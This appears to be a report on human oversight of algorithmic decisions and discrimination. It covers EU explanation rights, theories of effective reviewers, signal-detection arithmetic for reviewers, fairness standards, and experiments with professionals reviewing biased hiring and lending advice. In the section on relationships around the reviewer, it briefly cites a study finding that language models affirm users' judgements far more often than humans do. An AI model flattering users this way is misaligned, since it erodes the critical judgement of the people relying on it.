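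The dignity argument is that letting a machine alone settle something important about a person is disrespectful, even if the machine is right. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) ran three experiments on how people judge the justice of algorithmic decisions. Participants' concerns included arbitrariness, generalisation and indignity, although thinking about the automated nature of a decision could also ease concerns about justice.

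If human review is meant to respect dignity, the reviewer must give the case real attention, since a glance and a click show little respect. But a reviewer can respect every applicant and still refuse people from one group too often. Evidence that reviewers fail to reduce bias would therefore defeat the argument that review corrects biased decisions, but not the argument that it respects dignity. An organisation faced with such evidence could still defend its use of reviewers, but not as a protection against discrimination.

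### From an explanation to a remedy

For review to make an organisation accountable, five things have to happen in order. Take a bank whose software recommends refusing a loan:

1. The system gives reasons for its result. If it gives only a score, the loan officer must either trust the score or assess the application from scratch.
2. The officer understands the reasons. Otherwise the officer can repeat them to the customer but cannot tell a sound reason from an error in the data.
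3. The officer can act on them. Without the authority and time to change the result, an officer who finds a mistake can only apologise for it.
4. The bank records the result, the decision and the reasons. If it does not, nobody can later reconstruct the case or count how often officers override the system for different groups.
5. The customer can contest the decision before somebody with the power to change it. Without this step, an explanation only tells customers why they lost.

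Ensuring that reviewers understand a system is harder than the AI Act suggests. Sterz and colleagues note that Article 14 calls for reviewers to interpret the system's output but does not mention its input. An officer who does not know what "length of residence" measures will not notice that the system has counted from the wrong date. Reviewers may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without checking what the explanation says. Later sections cover experiments on this problem.

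Record-keeping can also backfire. Sterz and colleagues warn that if reviewers must file a report only when they override a result, they may accept results they doubt. An organisation could reduce this risk by asking for reasons whether or not the reviewer agrees with the system, though this would take more staff time.

Some of the steps depend on the provider, the company that built the system. Under the AI Act, the provider identifies the technical oversight measures, often without knowing how the customer will use the system. Corrêa and colleagues suggest that a customer may want its reviewers to check a case independently before they consult the system's output, to prevent over-reliance. The customer cannot arrange this if the provider's software displays the output first. The Act does not require the provider and customer to plan oversight together before first use, and it does not guarantee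 reviewers enough time. Corrêa and colleagues recommend that the two plan together anyway, and that the customer tell its reviewers when to check results and how long to spend on them.

### The right to an explanation

EU law gives people some help with the first and last of these steps. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles a person subject to automated decision-making to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

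A mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring firm, rated her credit as too weak. When she asked how the firm had reached that result, it resisted explaining, citing trade secrets.

The Court held that the firm must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The firm might satisfy the duty by telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result. The Court linked her right to an explanation to the GDPR's right to contest an automated decision, since people cannot effectively challenge a decision they do not understand.

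If a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law cannot give trade secrets automatic priority.

An explanation of what would have changed a decision can expose a proxy for a protected characteristic. If a customer learns that she would have got the contract with a different postcode, she has good reason to ask what the postcode stands for. She still does not know how often the firm rejects other women or other immigrants, so she may be unable to prove indirect discrimination. The right to an explanation is clearest for solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, and lawyers disagree about how far it extends to decisions in which a human reviewer takes a real part.

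Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap. It lets people ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements of a decision and the AI system's role in the procedure. It covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems on the Act's list, even if a human makes the final decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person asking, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

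Article 86 does not give the person a right to have the decision changed, so they must seek any appeal under other law. EU or national law can make exceptions to the article, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. British claimants cannot use it because the AI Act does not govern DWP.

### What makes a reviewer effective

Sterz and colleagues, a group from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, start from the aim of reducing risk and ask what a person needs in order to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions, which DWP's official meets to different degrees when reviewing a request for an advance:

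- *Causal power* is the ability to make a relevant difference. The official can approve or decline the request, but cannot undo the model's selection of the claimant or the delay it caused.
- *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation and about the available remedies. With the risk rating hidden, the official knows enough to judge the request but not to notice that the model keeps flagging people unfairly.
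- *Self-control* means being able to choose a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion or monotony can undermine it, so an official who knows what a careful check requires may fail to carry one out at the end of a long shift.
- *Fitting intentions* means wanting to do the job properly. An official who must both stop fraud and protect claimants from unfair refusals has a conflict of roles, especially if managers measure only the fraud.

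The first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. On this account, the official can be responsible for a careless refusal but not for a biased selection. The people who built, approved and monitor the model are responsible for the selection.

Hiding the rating can help reviewers judge a case independently. Sterz and colleagues warn that a score can act as an anchor, drawing a reviewer's attention to facts that agree with it, and suggest showing the system's output only after reviewers have made up their own minds. DWP never shows its officials the rating, so they cannot learn where the model goes wrong. Revealing it after an official has recorded a decision might preserve most of this independence and let officials report patterns, though over time they could learn to anticipate what the model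 flags.

Melanie Fink, a legal scholar at Leiden, groups the AI Act's requirements under the reviewer's authority, comprehension and working environment. Her chapter, summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), also warns against assuming that a human in the loop automatically makes decisions fairer. Her headings omit the reviewer's intentions, much as Article 14 does. Sterz and colleagues attribute the Act's omission to its focus on actions rather than subjective intentions. The Act leaves the racist admissions reviewer largely to discrimination law.

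### Review as cover for a flawed system

Ben Green doubts that policymakers should rely on human reviewers at all. Green's survey of 41 policies, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), found that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight the policies require. As a result, the policies legitimise faulty or controversial systems, because agencies and vendors can point to the reviewer when critics object.

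Green would therefore reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision and present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One reply is that the evidence is mixed and that it is still unclear what counts as effective oversight. Sterz and colleagues point to cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and warn against discarding useful review along with the review that fails. This is an argument against abolishing review, but Green's demand for evidence is compatible with keeping it wherever it works.

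Deciding what would count as success is harder. Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, notes that safety has an obvious benchmark, avoiding deaths and injuries, while people disagree about what outcomes are fair. Comparing parity ratios before and after review would at least show whether reviewers had widened a difference between groups.

### Blame for the nearest person

The researcher Madeleine Elish objects that a human in the loop may be blamed without having had much control. Her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones* compares operators to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. The nearest operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

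One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Much of the blame nevertheless fell on the operators. Corrêa and colleagues also draw on Elish's account of how automation weakens operators' skills and how people struggle to take over when it fails, just when everyone expects them to perform best.

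The DWP official is in a similar position. By calling the official's decision the "ultimate safeguard", the department makes it easy to treat a wrongful refusal as one person's mistake, even if the model sent that person a badly skewed set of files. But an official who ignores clear evidence that a claimant is honest does deserve blame, whatever the model did.

The four conditions make people responsible only for what they could know and change, and allow several people to share responsibility for one harm. Corrêa and colleagues call appointed reviewers the "last and weakest link", and want the organisation that uses a system to define and test the reviewers' tasks before assigning them.

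### Building distrust into the institution

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that reviewers are fallible and proposes designing oversight to compensate for their failings. Democracies do something similar when they hold regular elections and divide power between institutions. Because these arrangements guard against incompetent or self-interested officials, they give citizens grounds to trust the system.

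Laux distinguishes two degrees of oversight. A first-degree overseer, such as a caseworker, can influence the initial decision, while a second-degree overseer corrects it afterwards. The second degree is broader than system-level oversight because it includes one claimant's appeal as well as an audit of thousands of decisions. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) name the roles according to this distinction because they find existing terms such as "human in the loop" too ambiguous.

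Either kind of overseer can lack competence or have the wrong incentives. Laux proposes six principles in response:

- Justification: an organisation shows that its overseers are competent, ideally by testing them.
- Periodical mandates: auditors rotate, so that they do not come to depend on repeat business from the companies they check.
- Collective decisions: several people decide together, in case one has a bias or a bad motive.
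- Limited competence: oversight bodies check one another, and none of them holds all the power.
- Justiciability and accountability: people can appeal or sue when oversight fails.
- Transparency: the organisation publishes how its oversight works and how well its overseers perform.

The principles sometimes conflict. Rotation makes auditors more independent, but new auditors know less about the system. Laux expects the principles to improve incentives more than competence. For example, the AI Act's rule that two people must verify a biometric match may guard against one person's bad motives, but combining only two judgements usually adds little accuracy. He suggests adding a third person if accuracy is the aim. But a group corrects its members' biases only if those biases differ, so three officers who share a prejudice will probably agree on the wrong match.

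This approach partly answers Green's objection because it requires reviewers to be tested before they are trusted. Laux designed it mainly for public bodies, and parts of it require funding for independent auditors and appeal bodies. A department that adopted only the cheapest principles, such as publishing a description of its oversight, could look trustworthy without having earned that trust.

### The people around the reviewer

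Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that the debate has focused too much on one person and one machine. Drawing on research into professions such as radiology, policing and law, she treats expertise as something people develop by working with others. On this view, good oversight depends on reviewers' relationships with their colleagues, the system's developers and the people their decisions affect.

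AI can weaken the first of these relationships. A precise-looking risk score may discourage a caseworker from asking a colleague for a second opinion. Banks also cites a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than humans did. Users preferred and trusted the models that affirmed them, which suggests that professionals who rely on such models may become less willing to hear criticism.

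Relationships with developers matter because reviewers see problems that developers can fix. In a benefits office, several officials might notice that they keep clearing people who have recently moved house. They could tell the developers, who could then check whether the model gave too much weight to a new address. At DWP the officials do not know which files the model selected, so they would find it harder to trace such a pattern to the model. Claimants could add facts that neither group has, such as why people in their position move so often.

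The relational account is more useful for identifying neglected sources of knowledge than for predicting when review will reduce discrimination. A close team can share a stereotype as easily as a useful observation, and developers may ignore complaints about problems that are expensive to fix. Lawmakers would also struggle to require good working relationships, but they could require organisations to provide a channel for reviewers and claimants to report suspected errors, and to reply to those reports.

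## What a reviewer of single cases can and cannot detect

Reviewers can correct or report an error only if they notice it. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses this task with signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people judge whether a faint sound is present. In human review, the signal is an unfair output, such as a fraud flag on an honest claimant, which the reviewer has to distinguish from fair outputs.

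Signal detection theory separates two qualities that a simple accuracy score combines. Sensitivity is a reviewer's ability to tell unfair outputs from fair ones. Response bias is how readily the reviewer calls an output unfair given the same evidence, and it need not involve prejudice.

### Sensitivity and response bias

An analyst can calculate both qualities from H, the share of unfair outputs the reviewer rejects, and F, the share of fair outputs the reviewer rejects.

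> Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)  
> Response bias: c = −(z(H) + z(F)) ÷ 2

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A share of 0.5 gives 0, larger shares give positive numbers, and smaller ones give negative numbers. A reviewer who rejects fair and unfair outputs equally often has a d′ of 0 and is only guessing. A positive c means the reviewer wants strong evidence before rejecting an output, and a negative c means weak evidence is enough.

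Suppose a reviewer rejects 60% of unfair outputs and 20% of fair ones:

> d′ = 0.253 − (−0.842) ≈ 1.10  
> c = −(0.253 − 0.842) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.29

This reviewer does much better than chance and is slightly reluctant to reject, but if only 5% of outputs are unfair, most of the rejections will still be mistakes. Of 1,000 outputs, the reviewer rejects 30 of the 50 unfair ones and 190 of the 950 fair ones, so only 30 of 220 rejections, about 14%, are correct. Accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer's value when unfair outputs are this rare. A colleague who approved all 1,000 outputs would be right 950 times, compared with 790 for this reviewer, but would catch none of the unfair ones.

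The table shows what happens if the same reviewer becomes more or less willing to reject, with d′ held at 1.10.

| Reviewer's approach | c | Unfair outputs rejected, of 50 | Fair outputs rejected, of 950 | Correct share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only on strong evidence | 1.20 | 13 | 38 | 25% |
| As in the example | 0.29 | 30 | 190 | 14% |
| Rejects on weak evidence | −0.55 | 43 | 475 | 8% |

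A manager can change a reviewer's approach with an instruction or a target, but each additional unfair output caught then brings more mistaken rejections. Avoiding that trade-off requires higher sensitivity, which might come from better information or more time. If the reviewer still caught 30 of the 50 unfair outputs, F would have to fall to about 3% for half of the rejections to be correct. This would require a d′ of about 2.1, nearly double its value in the example.

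A reviewer can also apply different thresholds to different groups. If this reviewer demanded strong evidence before rejecting an output against an immigrant but used the example's threshold for everyone else, the review would correct about a quarter of the unfair outputs against immigrants and 60% of those against other people. This is one form of selective adherence, and training reviewers to read files better would not necessarily remove it.

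Jakob, Shechter and colleagues (2026), in *On Bias in Detecting Bias*, found that such thresholds move when people look for sex discrimination in pay decisions. Participants' expectations about who typically suffers discrimination affected their response bias. The harm a decision caused had a small effect on their sensitivity and a large effect on their response bias. Software design may also affect the threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that how an AI system interacts with users can shift their threshold for evidence, that equal accuracy can hide this shift, and that expertise in the field does not protect users from it.

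### A careful reviewer and an unchanged ratio

Even a good reviewer can leave a disparity between groups as large as it was before the review. Suppose a welfare office runs a fraud model on two groups of claimants, A and B. A reviewer checks every flagged file and clears 30% of the honest people flagged in each group. For simplicity, assume the reviewer never clears a fraudster.

| | Group A | Group B |
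|---|---|---|
| Claimants | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fraudsters among them | 500 | 500 |
| Fraudsters flagged | 400 | 400 |
| Honest people flagged | 1,600 | 600 |
| Honest people still flagged after review | 1,120 | 420 |

The review spares 660 honest people, 480 of them in group A, which is a real benefit. But the parity ratio for wrongful flags stays at 2.67, from 1,600 ÷ 600 before review to 1,120 ÷ 420 after it, because the reviewer removes the same share of wrongful flags from both groups. A reviewer who cleared 90% of the wrongly flagged people would leave 160 in group A and 60 in the other group, and the ratio would still be 2.67.

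To leave equal numbers, the reviewer would have to clear about 74% of the honest people in group A and still only 30% of those in group B. Even reducing the ratio to 1.25 would require clearing about 67% in group A. The reviewer could not tell from an individual file that this was necessary. If the groups differ by ethnicity, deliberately being more lenient towards one would also mean treating people differently because of a protected trait.

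It would also let more fraud through. A more realistic reviewer, with the d′ of 1.10 from the earlier example, would mistakenly clear about 5% of flagged fraudsters (21 of the 400 in each group) when clearing 30% of honest people. At the same d′, a reviewer who cleared 74% of honest people in group A would also clear about 32% of its flagged fraudsters, or 129 people.

Developers have better options than reviewers of single cases because they can change the model. If one feature, such as the age of a bank account, caused most of the additional wrongful flags in group A, they could remove it and measure how much fraud the model then missed.

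The example assumes that honest people are equally easy to clear in both groups, which may be wrong. If the model penalises new bank accounts, and claimants in group A can easily document why theirs are new, a reviewer will clear more of them and the ratio will fall. If reviewers trust group A's documents less, the ratio will rise. An office has to measure the ratio in its own cases to find out which happens there.

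### People the reviewer never sees

A reviewer who sees only selected cases can remove people from the selection but cannot add anyone. In the hiring example from the start, software shortlisted 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. A recruiter who sees only those 80 applications could equalise the rates by dropping 20 men, but that would not help the 70 women the software rejected, even if some were better candidates than the people on the list.

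In the welfare example, selection is a burden, so an honest person whom the model leaves out does not need the reviewer's help. Without the unflagged files, however, the reviewer cannot see the disparity. The reviewer receives 2,000 files from group A and 1,000 from group B, which would be unremarkable if group A had twice as many claimants. But the groups are the same size, so the model flags 20% of group A and 10% of group B, and the flagged files do not show these rates. The police in *Bridges* had the same gap in their records.

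Jakob and colleagues give the everyday example of someone who sees a civil servant being unfriendly to an immigrant. The observer may not know how the official treats everyone else, and without that comparison cannot tell discrimination from general rudeness.

An organisation can partly fill the gap by sending reviewers a random sample of the cases the software did not select, as DWP does. In hiring, reviewing a sample of rejected applications would let recruiters reinstate a few suitable applicants and help the employer estimate how many such applicants the software rejects in each group.

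### How many people a comparison needs

Chance can create or hide a difference between groups in a small sample, even one that includes people whom the system did not flag. Statisticians usually plan a comparison with 5% significance and 80% power. The first figure means that the test will wrongly report a difference in 5% of samples when none exists, and the second that it will find a real difference of the expected size in 80% of samples. To tell a 20% flag rate from a 10% rate, a standard formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

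> n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 − 0.10)² ≈ 196

The comparison therefore needs roughly 200 people from each group. The system would flag about 60 of those 400 people, and the other 340 would never reach a reviewer. Detecting a smaller difference, such as 12% against 10%, takes about 3,800 people per group. If a group makes up only 5% of claimants, an analyst would have to draw about 4,000 claimants at random to find 200 of its members.

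A busy caseworker might handle enough files over several months to detect a disparity between groups, but would still have to record each claimant's group and obtain figures for the claimants who were never flagged, which is an analyst's job.

### When nobody agrees on the correct answer

Nobody can calculate H and F without first deciding which outputs are unfair. The welfare example specified who was honest, but real organisations rarely have such a record. *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias* (2024) identifies the lack of a "gold standard", a label showing what the correct decision would have been, as the usual obstacle to finding out whether mistaken decisions fall more heavily on one group.

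Even a reviewer with all the facts could not always settle whether a decision was fair, because people disagree about what fairness requires. Langer and colleagues therefore make the choice of a fairness standard part of their method. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) retells Langer and colleagues' hiring example, in which a provider promises that its software will meet the 80% rule. The software selects 3 of 10 women and 4 of 10 men, a parity ratio of 0.75, which is below the promised 0.8. The employer may still conclude that the selection was fair. This is reasonable with so few applicants, since selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal.

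The provider's figure does not bind the employer's reviewer either. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a reviewer protecting applicants' fundamental rights should look to EU discrimination law, where courts have relied more on context and judicial intuition than on statistics. The provider, the employer and a judge could therefore each assess the same shortlist differently.

Two reasonable standards of fairness can also conflict. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 claimants in group C commit fraud, but only 500 of the 10,000 in group D. A model catches 80% of the fraudsters in each group, and half of its flags in each group are correct. Flagged people in both groups are then equally likely to have committed fraud, which is the main idea of a standard called calibration. But the model wrongly flags 800 of the 9,000 honest people in group C, about 9%, and only 400 of the 9,500 in group D, about 4%, so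 honest people in group C have good reason to complain that they are more likely to be flagged.

This was the issue in the dispute over COMPAS, a program used in American courts to predict whether offenders will reoffend. Critics called it unfair because it wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black offenders than for white ones. Some defenders replied that fairness requires only calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, objects that people do not usually think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased.

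A caseworker with one file from group C can check whether the claimant's documents support the flag, and correct it if they do not, but cannot resolve the dispute. Case-level review is therefore much better suited to finding factual mistakes than to deciding whether a pattern of flags is fair. An organisation that wants its reviewers to do both should at least choose the standard of fairness for them. Otherwise, two conscientious reviewers may reject different outputs for equally defensible reasons.

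### Who may see the group data

Comparing groups requires data about who belongs to them, and EU law restricts the use of the most sensitive kinds, such as data on ethnicity, religion and health. Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a.

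Article 4a keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems and extends it to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. According to the regulation's preamble, bias can also result from what the user of a system does. The extension matters for human review because reviewers usually work for the organisation that uses the system. That organisation now has a clearer legal basis for checking whether its own staff add to a disparity.

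An organisation may use sensitive data to correct bias only if it cannot do so with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data. It must secure the sensitive data with measures such as pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes, and let only authorised people see them. It may not pass them to anyone else, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. In January 2026, Europe's data protection bodies had asked for clear limits and robust safeguards, according to National Law Review.

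An organisation that uses a high-risk system may therefore look for bias in this way, but Article 4a does not require it to. The organisation may also lack the data it needs, as DWP does for most protected traits.

A caseworker will seldom be authorised to see group data such as ethnicity. One claimant's ethnicity reveals no pattern of discrimination, and displaying it could prompt the prejudice that the review is supposed to prevent. It is usually better for an analyst to hold the group data separately and for the caseworker to decide without them, although a name or place of birth in the file may still reveal the claimant's group.

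### What system-level oversight adds

An analyst with group data can compare parity ratios before and after review and track how often reviewers override flags in each group.

A higher override rate for one group can be mistaken for favouritism towards it. In the simple welfare example, honest people who are flagged have the same 30% chance of being cleared in both groups. The reviewer still clears 480 of the 2,000 people flagged in group A (24%) and 180 of the 1,000 flagged in group B (18%), because 80% of group A's flags are wrong, against 60% of group B's. A rule requiring equal override rates would make honest people's chances unequal. If the reviewer cleared 20% of the flags in each group, and cleared only honest people, a flagged honest person would have a 25% chance of being cleared in group A and a 33% chance in group B.

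An organisation needs some cases with known answers to interpret override rates, and it can create them. An auditor writes fictitious files, gives some of them a wrong result and mixes them in with the real ones. The auditor can then calculate H and F for each reviewer or office. Pairs of files that differ only in having names associated with different groups would show whether reviewers apply different thresholds to those groups.

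The experiments by Jakob and colleagues provide a model for testing reviewers with planted cases. Participants first learned a rule for awarding pay rises based on three performance scores. They then saw employees' names, portraits and scores alongside a panel's decisions, and flagged any decisions they suspected of bias. Because the researchers knew which decisions broke the rule, they could measure sensitivity and response bias separately. The right answer is less clear in welfare files, so an auditor would need several experts to agree on it before planting a case.

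A test also needs many planted cases. If reviewers reject 30 of 50 planted unfair results, the estimate of H is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Comparing two groups takes more cases, and reviewers may learn to recognise the planted ones. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, by Langer, Lazar and Baum, describes the choice as one between simple checklists, which may not work, and tests of people's actual performance, which take a lot of resources. For a department that processes many thousands of claims, planting a few hundred files seems a reasonable amount of work to find out whether its safeguard works.

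Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a single decision will rarely prove automation bias, but they suggest that experts could check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. For example, a reviewer who approves a long file in four seconds has probably not read it.

Reviewers can also receive some system-level information while they work. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes a fairness monitor that alerts reviewers to outputs that may be unfair. These alerts could help reviewers detect more unfair outputs. However, the monitor applies a fairness standard that someone other than the reviewer has chosen, and reviewers may assume that every output without an alert is fair.

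### Dividing the work

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, offer a framework for dividing these tasks, which grew out of a 2025 research seminar. It has at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight changes or stops single outputs before they cause harm. The caseworker who clears an honest claimant works here.
- Systemic oversight uses results from many cases to prevent future harm, including unfairness between groups. An analyst who found the 20% and 10% flag rates could have the model retrained, or change the reviewers' tasks and working conditions.
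- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A compliance officer could order the retraining if the people running the model were unwilling to do it.

The layers describe roles, so one person may work in more than one. People can also pass warnings between layers.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, which succeeds only if the relevant information is available and the person notices it and interprets it correctly. More time and training can help a caseworker notice and interpret what is in a file, but no single file contains a difference in flag rates between groups. An organisation worried about indirect discrimination would therefore do better to spend its money on analysts and good records than on more time and training for caseworkers.

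The researchers applied the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The same could happen between caseworkers and analysts if each group relies on the other to catch discrimination. These trials tested whether people could use the framework to plan and document oversight. The researchers leave open how to measure whether the resulting oversight reduces harm.

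## Experiments in which people review biased recommendations

Experimenters can measure how much of a system's bias gets past the people who review its recommendations, which most organisations cannot do. They set how biased the recommendations are, randomly assign reviewers to see them or not, and compare the decisions. Two large experiments have used this method, one with hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany, and the other with members of the American public who screened résumés. The professionals followed the advice far less closely than the Americans did, but bias reached the final decisions in both experiments.

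### Earlier work on scores and stereotypes

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked online participants to estimate the risk that criminal defendants would miss their court date or be arrested again before trial. Participants who saw a computer-generated risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they could not judge how accurate the score was. They also used the score unevenly, which raised their estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. A reviewer can therefore add a disparity without rejecting any scores, by giving a score more weight when it counts against members of one group.

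Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested for automation bias and selective adherence in three Dutch experiments. They found no automation bias, meaning that participants followed an algorithm no more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice. They found selective adherence in the second experiment. Participants followed advice more often when it matched a stereotype about a group, whether it came from the algorithm or the human expert. The third experiment, with civil servants, did not reproduce that result. It took place shortly after a national scandal over discriminatory fraud checks on parents who claimed childcare benefits, and the researchers suspected the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

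### The Joint Research Centre experiment

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. In the experiment, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for jobs or loans.

The applicants were 528 real members of the public in the two countries who had completed two tasks a few months earlier. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, and they decided how much to repay of a 100-point loan that would grow to 300 points once they received it. The professionals then chose among these people without knowing their results. HR staff tried to hire applicants who were good at sums, and bankers tried to lend to applicants who had repaid the most.

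The researchers trained models on the applicants' results to advise the professionals. A "generic" AI used age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. It graded men much higher than women, and Germans somewhat higher than Italians. A "fair" AI used the same information without gender and nationality. The team removed these traits after first trying software that adjusts a model to protect both at once, which did not give satisfactory results. The "fair" model was not necessarily fair, because income could still act as a proxy for gender, and experts at a later workshop questioned whether removing a trait guarantees fairness.

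Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair. The screen listed both applicants' traits, including an interview score that the researchers had calculated from a short questionnaire on motivation and confidence. Of the professionals, 460 chose without help, 474 with the fair AI and 477 with the generic AI. The AI graded every trait it treated as relevant, on a scale from two minuses to two pluses, and gave each applicant an overall grade.

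Participants knew more about the AI than most real reviewers do. Before they began, they recorded which traits mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred, and the researchers showed them the AI's preferences in the same format. Those with the generic AI read that its grades included the effect of gender and nationality, so relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Those with the fair AI read that relying on it would ensure they would not discriminate. The researchers told both groups they were free to ignore the advice.

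Good choices also earned participants a bonus on top of their participation fee. An HR participant received 4 points for every correct sum by one of the people they had hired, minus a 100-point wage. A banking participant received the amount one of their borrowers had repaid. At €4.30 per 100 points, the average bonus was about €6.00 in HR and €4.40 in banking.

### Weak influence, biased results

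Participants mostly decided for themselves. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, the largest gap in the experiment, they chose the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, although the researchers had preregistered a prediction that the fair AI would have more influence.

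Ignoring the advice cost participants money, as the average results of their choices show.

| | HR: correct sums by the person hired | Banking: points repaid by the borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Participants without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Participants with the fair AI | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Result of always following the fair AI | 61.2 | 114.9 |
| Participants with the generic AI | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Result of always following the generic AI | 64.8 | 119.8 |

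Without AI, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random, and having an AI did not noticeably help them. They would have done better by following its advice, so Gaudeul and colleagues diagnose algorithm aversion. But an HR participant who always followed the generic AI would have earned only about 20 points (€0.84) more. The researchers had also trained the models on the same 528 applicants, so some of the AI's advantage might disappear with new ones.

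The generic AI nevertheless changed who was chosen. Without AI, participants slightly favoured women when other traits were equal, a preference that came from the HR staff, not the bankers. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, reports that this preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. One passage in the longer report describes only a reduction in discrimination against men, but the report's breakdown by sex shows the reversal most clearly among male participants.

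The results for nationality were similar. The generic AI shifted choices against Italian applicants, most strongly among Italian participants, who had shown no such bias when they chose alone. The fair AI did not remove German participants' bias against Italian applicants.

The generic AI had little influence on each decision, but it could still reverse a preference because its recommendations kept favoring the same side. Suppose unaided reviewers choose the woman in 52 of every 100 pairs of a man and a woman. If the AI recommends the man in all 100 pairs, and each recommendation raises his chances by five percentage points, reviewers will choose only 47 women, even though each reviewer could truthfully say that they had ignored the AI nearly every time.

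Algorithm aversion is therefore an awkward label for this result, because reviewers should discount discriminatory recommendations, and these reviewers did. A bank that let the generic AI decide alone would presumably have discriminated more than they did. But they reduced the bias by paying little attention to any advice, so they also lost most of the benefit of the fair AI. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary for policymakers, warns that human oversight may perpetuate discrimination. That is true when the reviewers are compared with professionals who had no AI, but probably not when they are compared with an AI deciding alone.

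### Did participants use the advice selectively?

Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences, and followed the generic AI more often when its recommendations matched those preferences. The evidence for this selective adherence is weaker than the wording suggests, because a participant who never looked at the recommendations would also agree with them more often when they matched the participant's preferences. The researchers would need to show that the advice had more influence on people who already agreed with it.

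In the main test, participants who said they preferred women, or Italians, chose them more often, and this link was about equally strong with the fair AI, the generic AI and no AI. Preferences and advice each seem to have had a small, separate effect on the decision.

The same result is evidence against a subtler worry, which the researchers took from the economist Khan, that accurate advice might help a prejudiced reviewer discriminate more precisely. For example, a manager might hire a man unless the woman is better by at least two points. Suppose the woman's true quality is 7 and the man's is 6. Without AI, the manager misjudges them as 8 and 5 and hires the woman. With an AI that correctly reports 7 and 6, the manager hires the man. If this happened often, participants' stated preferences would have affected their choices more when they had an AI, but they did not. However, participants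 paid so little attention to the advice that they could hardly have used it in this way.

Warnings about the AI had little visible effect either. Participants rated the generic AI as no less fair than the fair one, even though the instructions told them the generic AI could lead them to discriminate. Those who said they relied on the AI followed it no more than those who said they did not. An organisation that asks its reviewers how much a system influences them should therefore treat the answers with suspicion.

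### What the professionals said afterwards

The researchers interviewed 13 volunteers from the experiment for an hour each, and seven of them, all Italian, returned for group workshops. They were broadly positive about AI, especially for processing data, but more reluctant to let it guide a decision and most reluctant to let it judge what a person is like in conversation. They also trusted it less as the stakes rose. One said that AI might help with financing a car but probably not a house.

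Many interviewees put their employer's interests ahead of their own sense of fairness. Some would accept a discriminatory recommendation if it fitted the company's strategy, and a German interviewee said that "a bank is there to make money, not to help people". Most did not know whether their company had any organised way of preventing discrimination, particularly by AI. These attitudes matter for legal tests that depend on whether a reviewer has the authority to change a result, because a loan officer may have that authority and still believe the job is to apply the bank's preferences, including unlawful ones.

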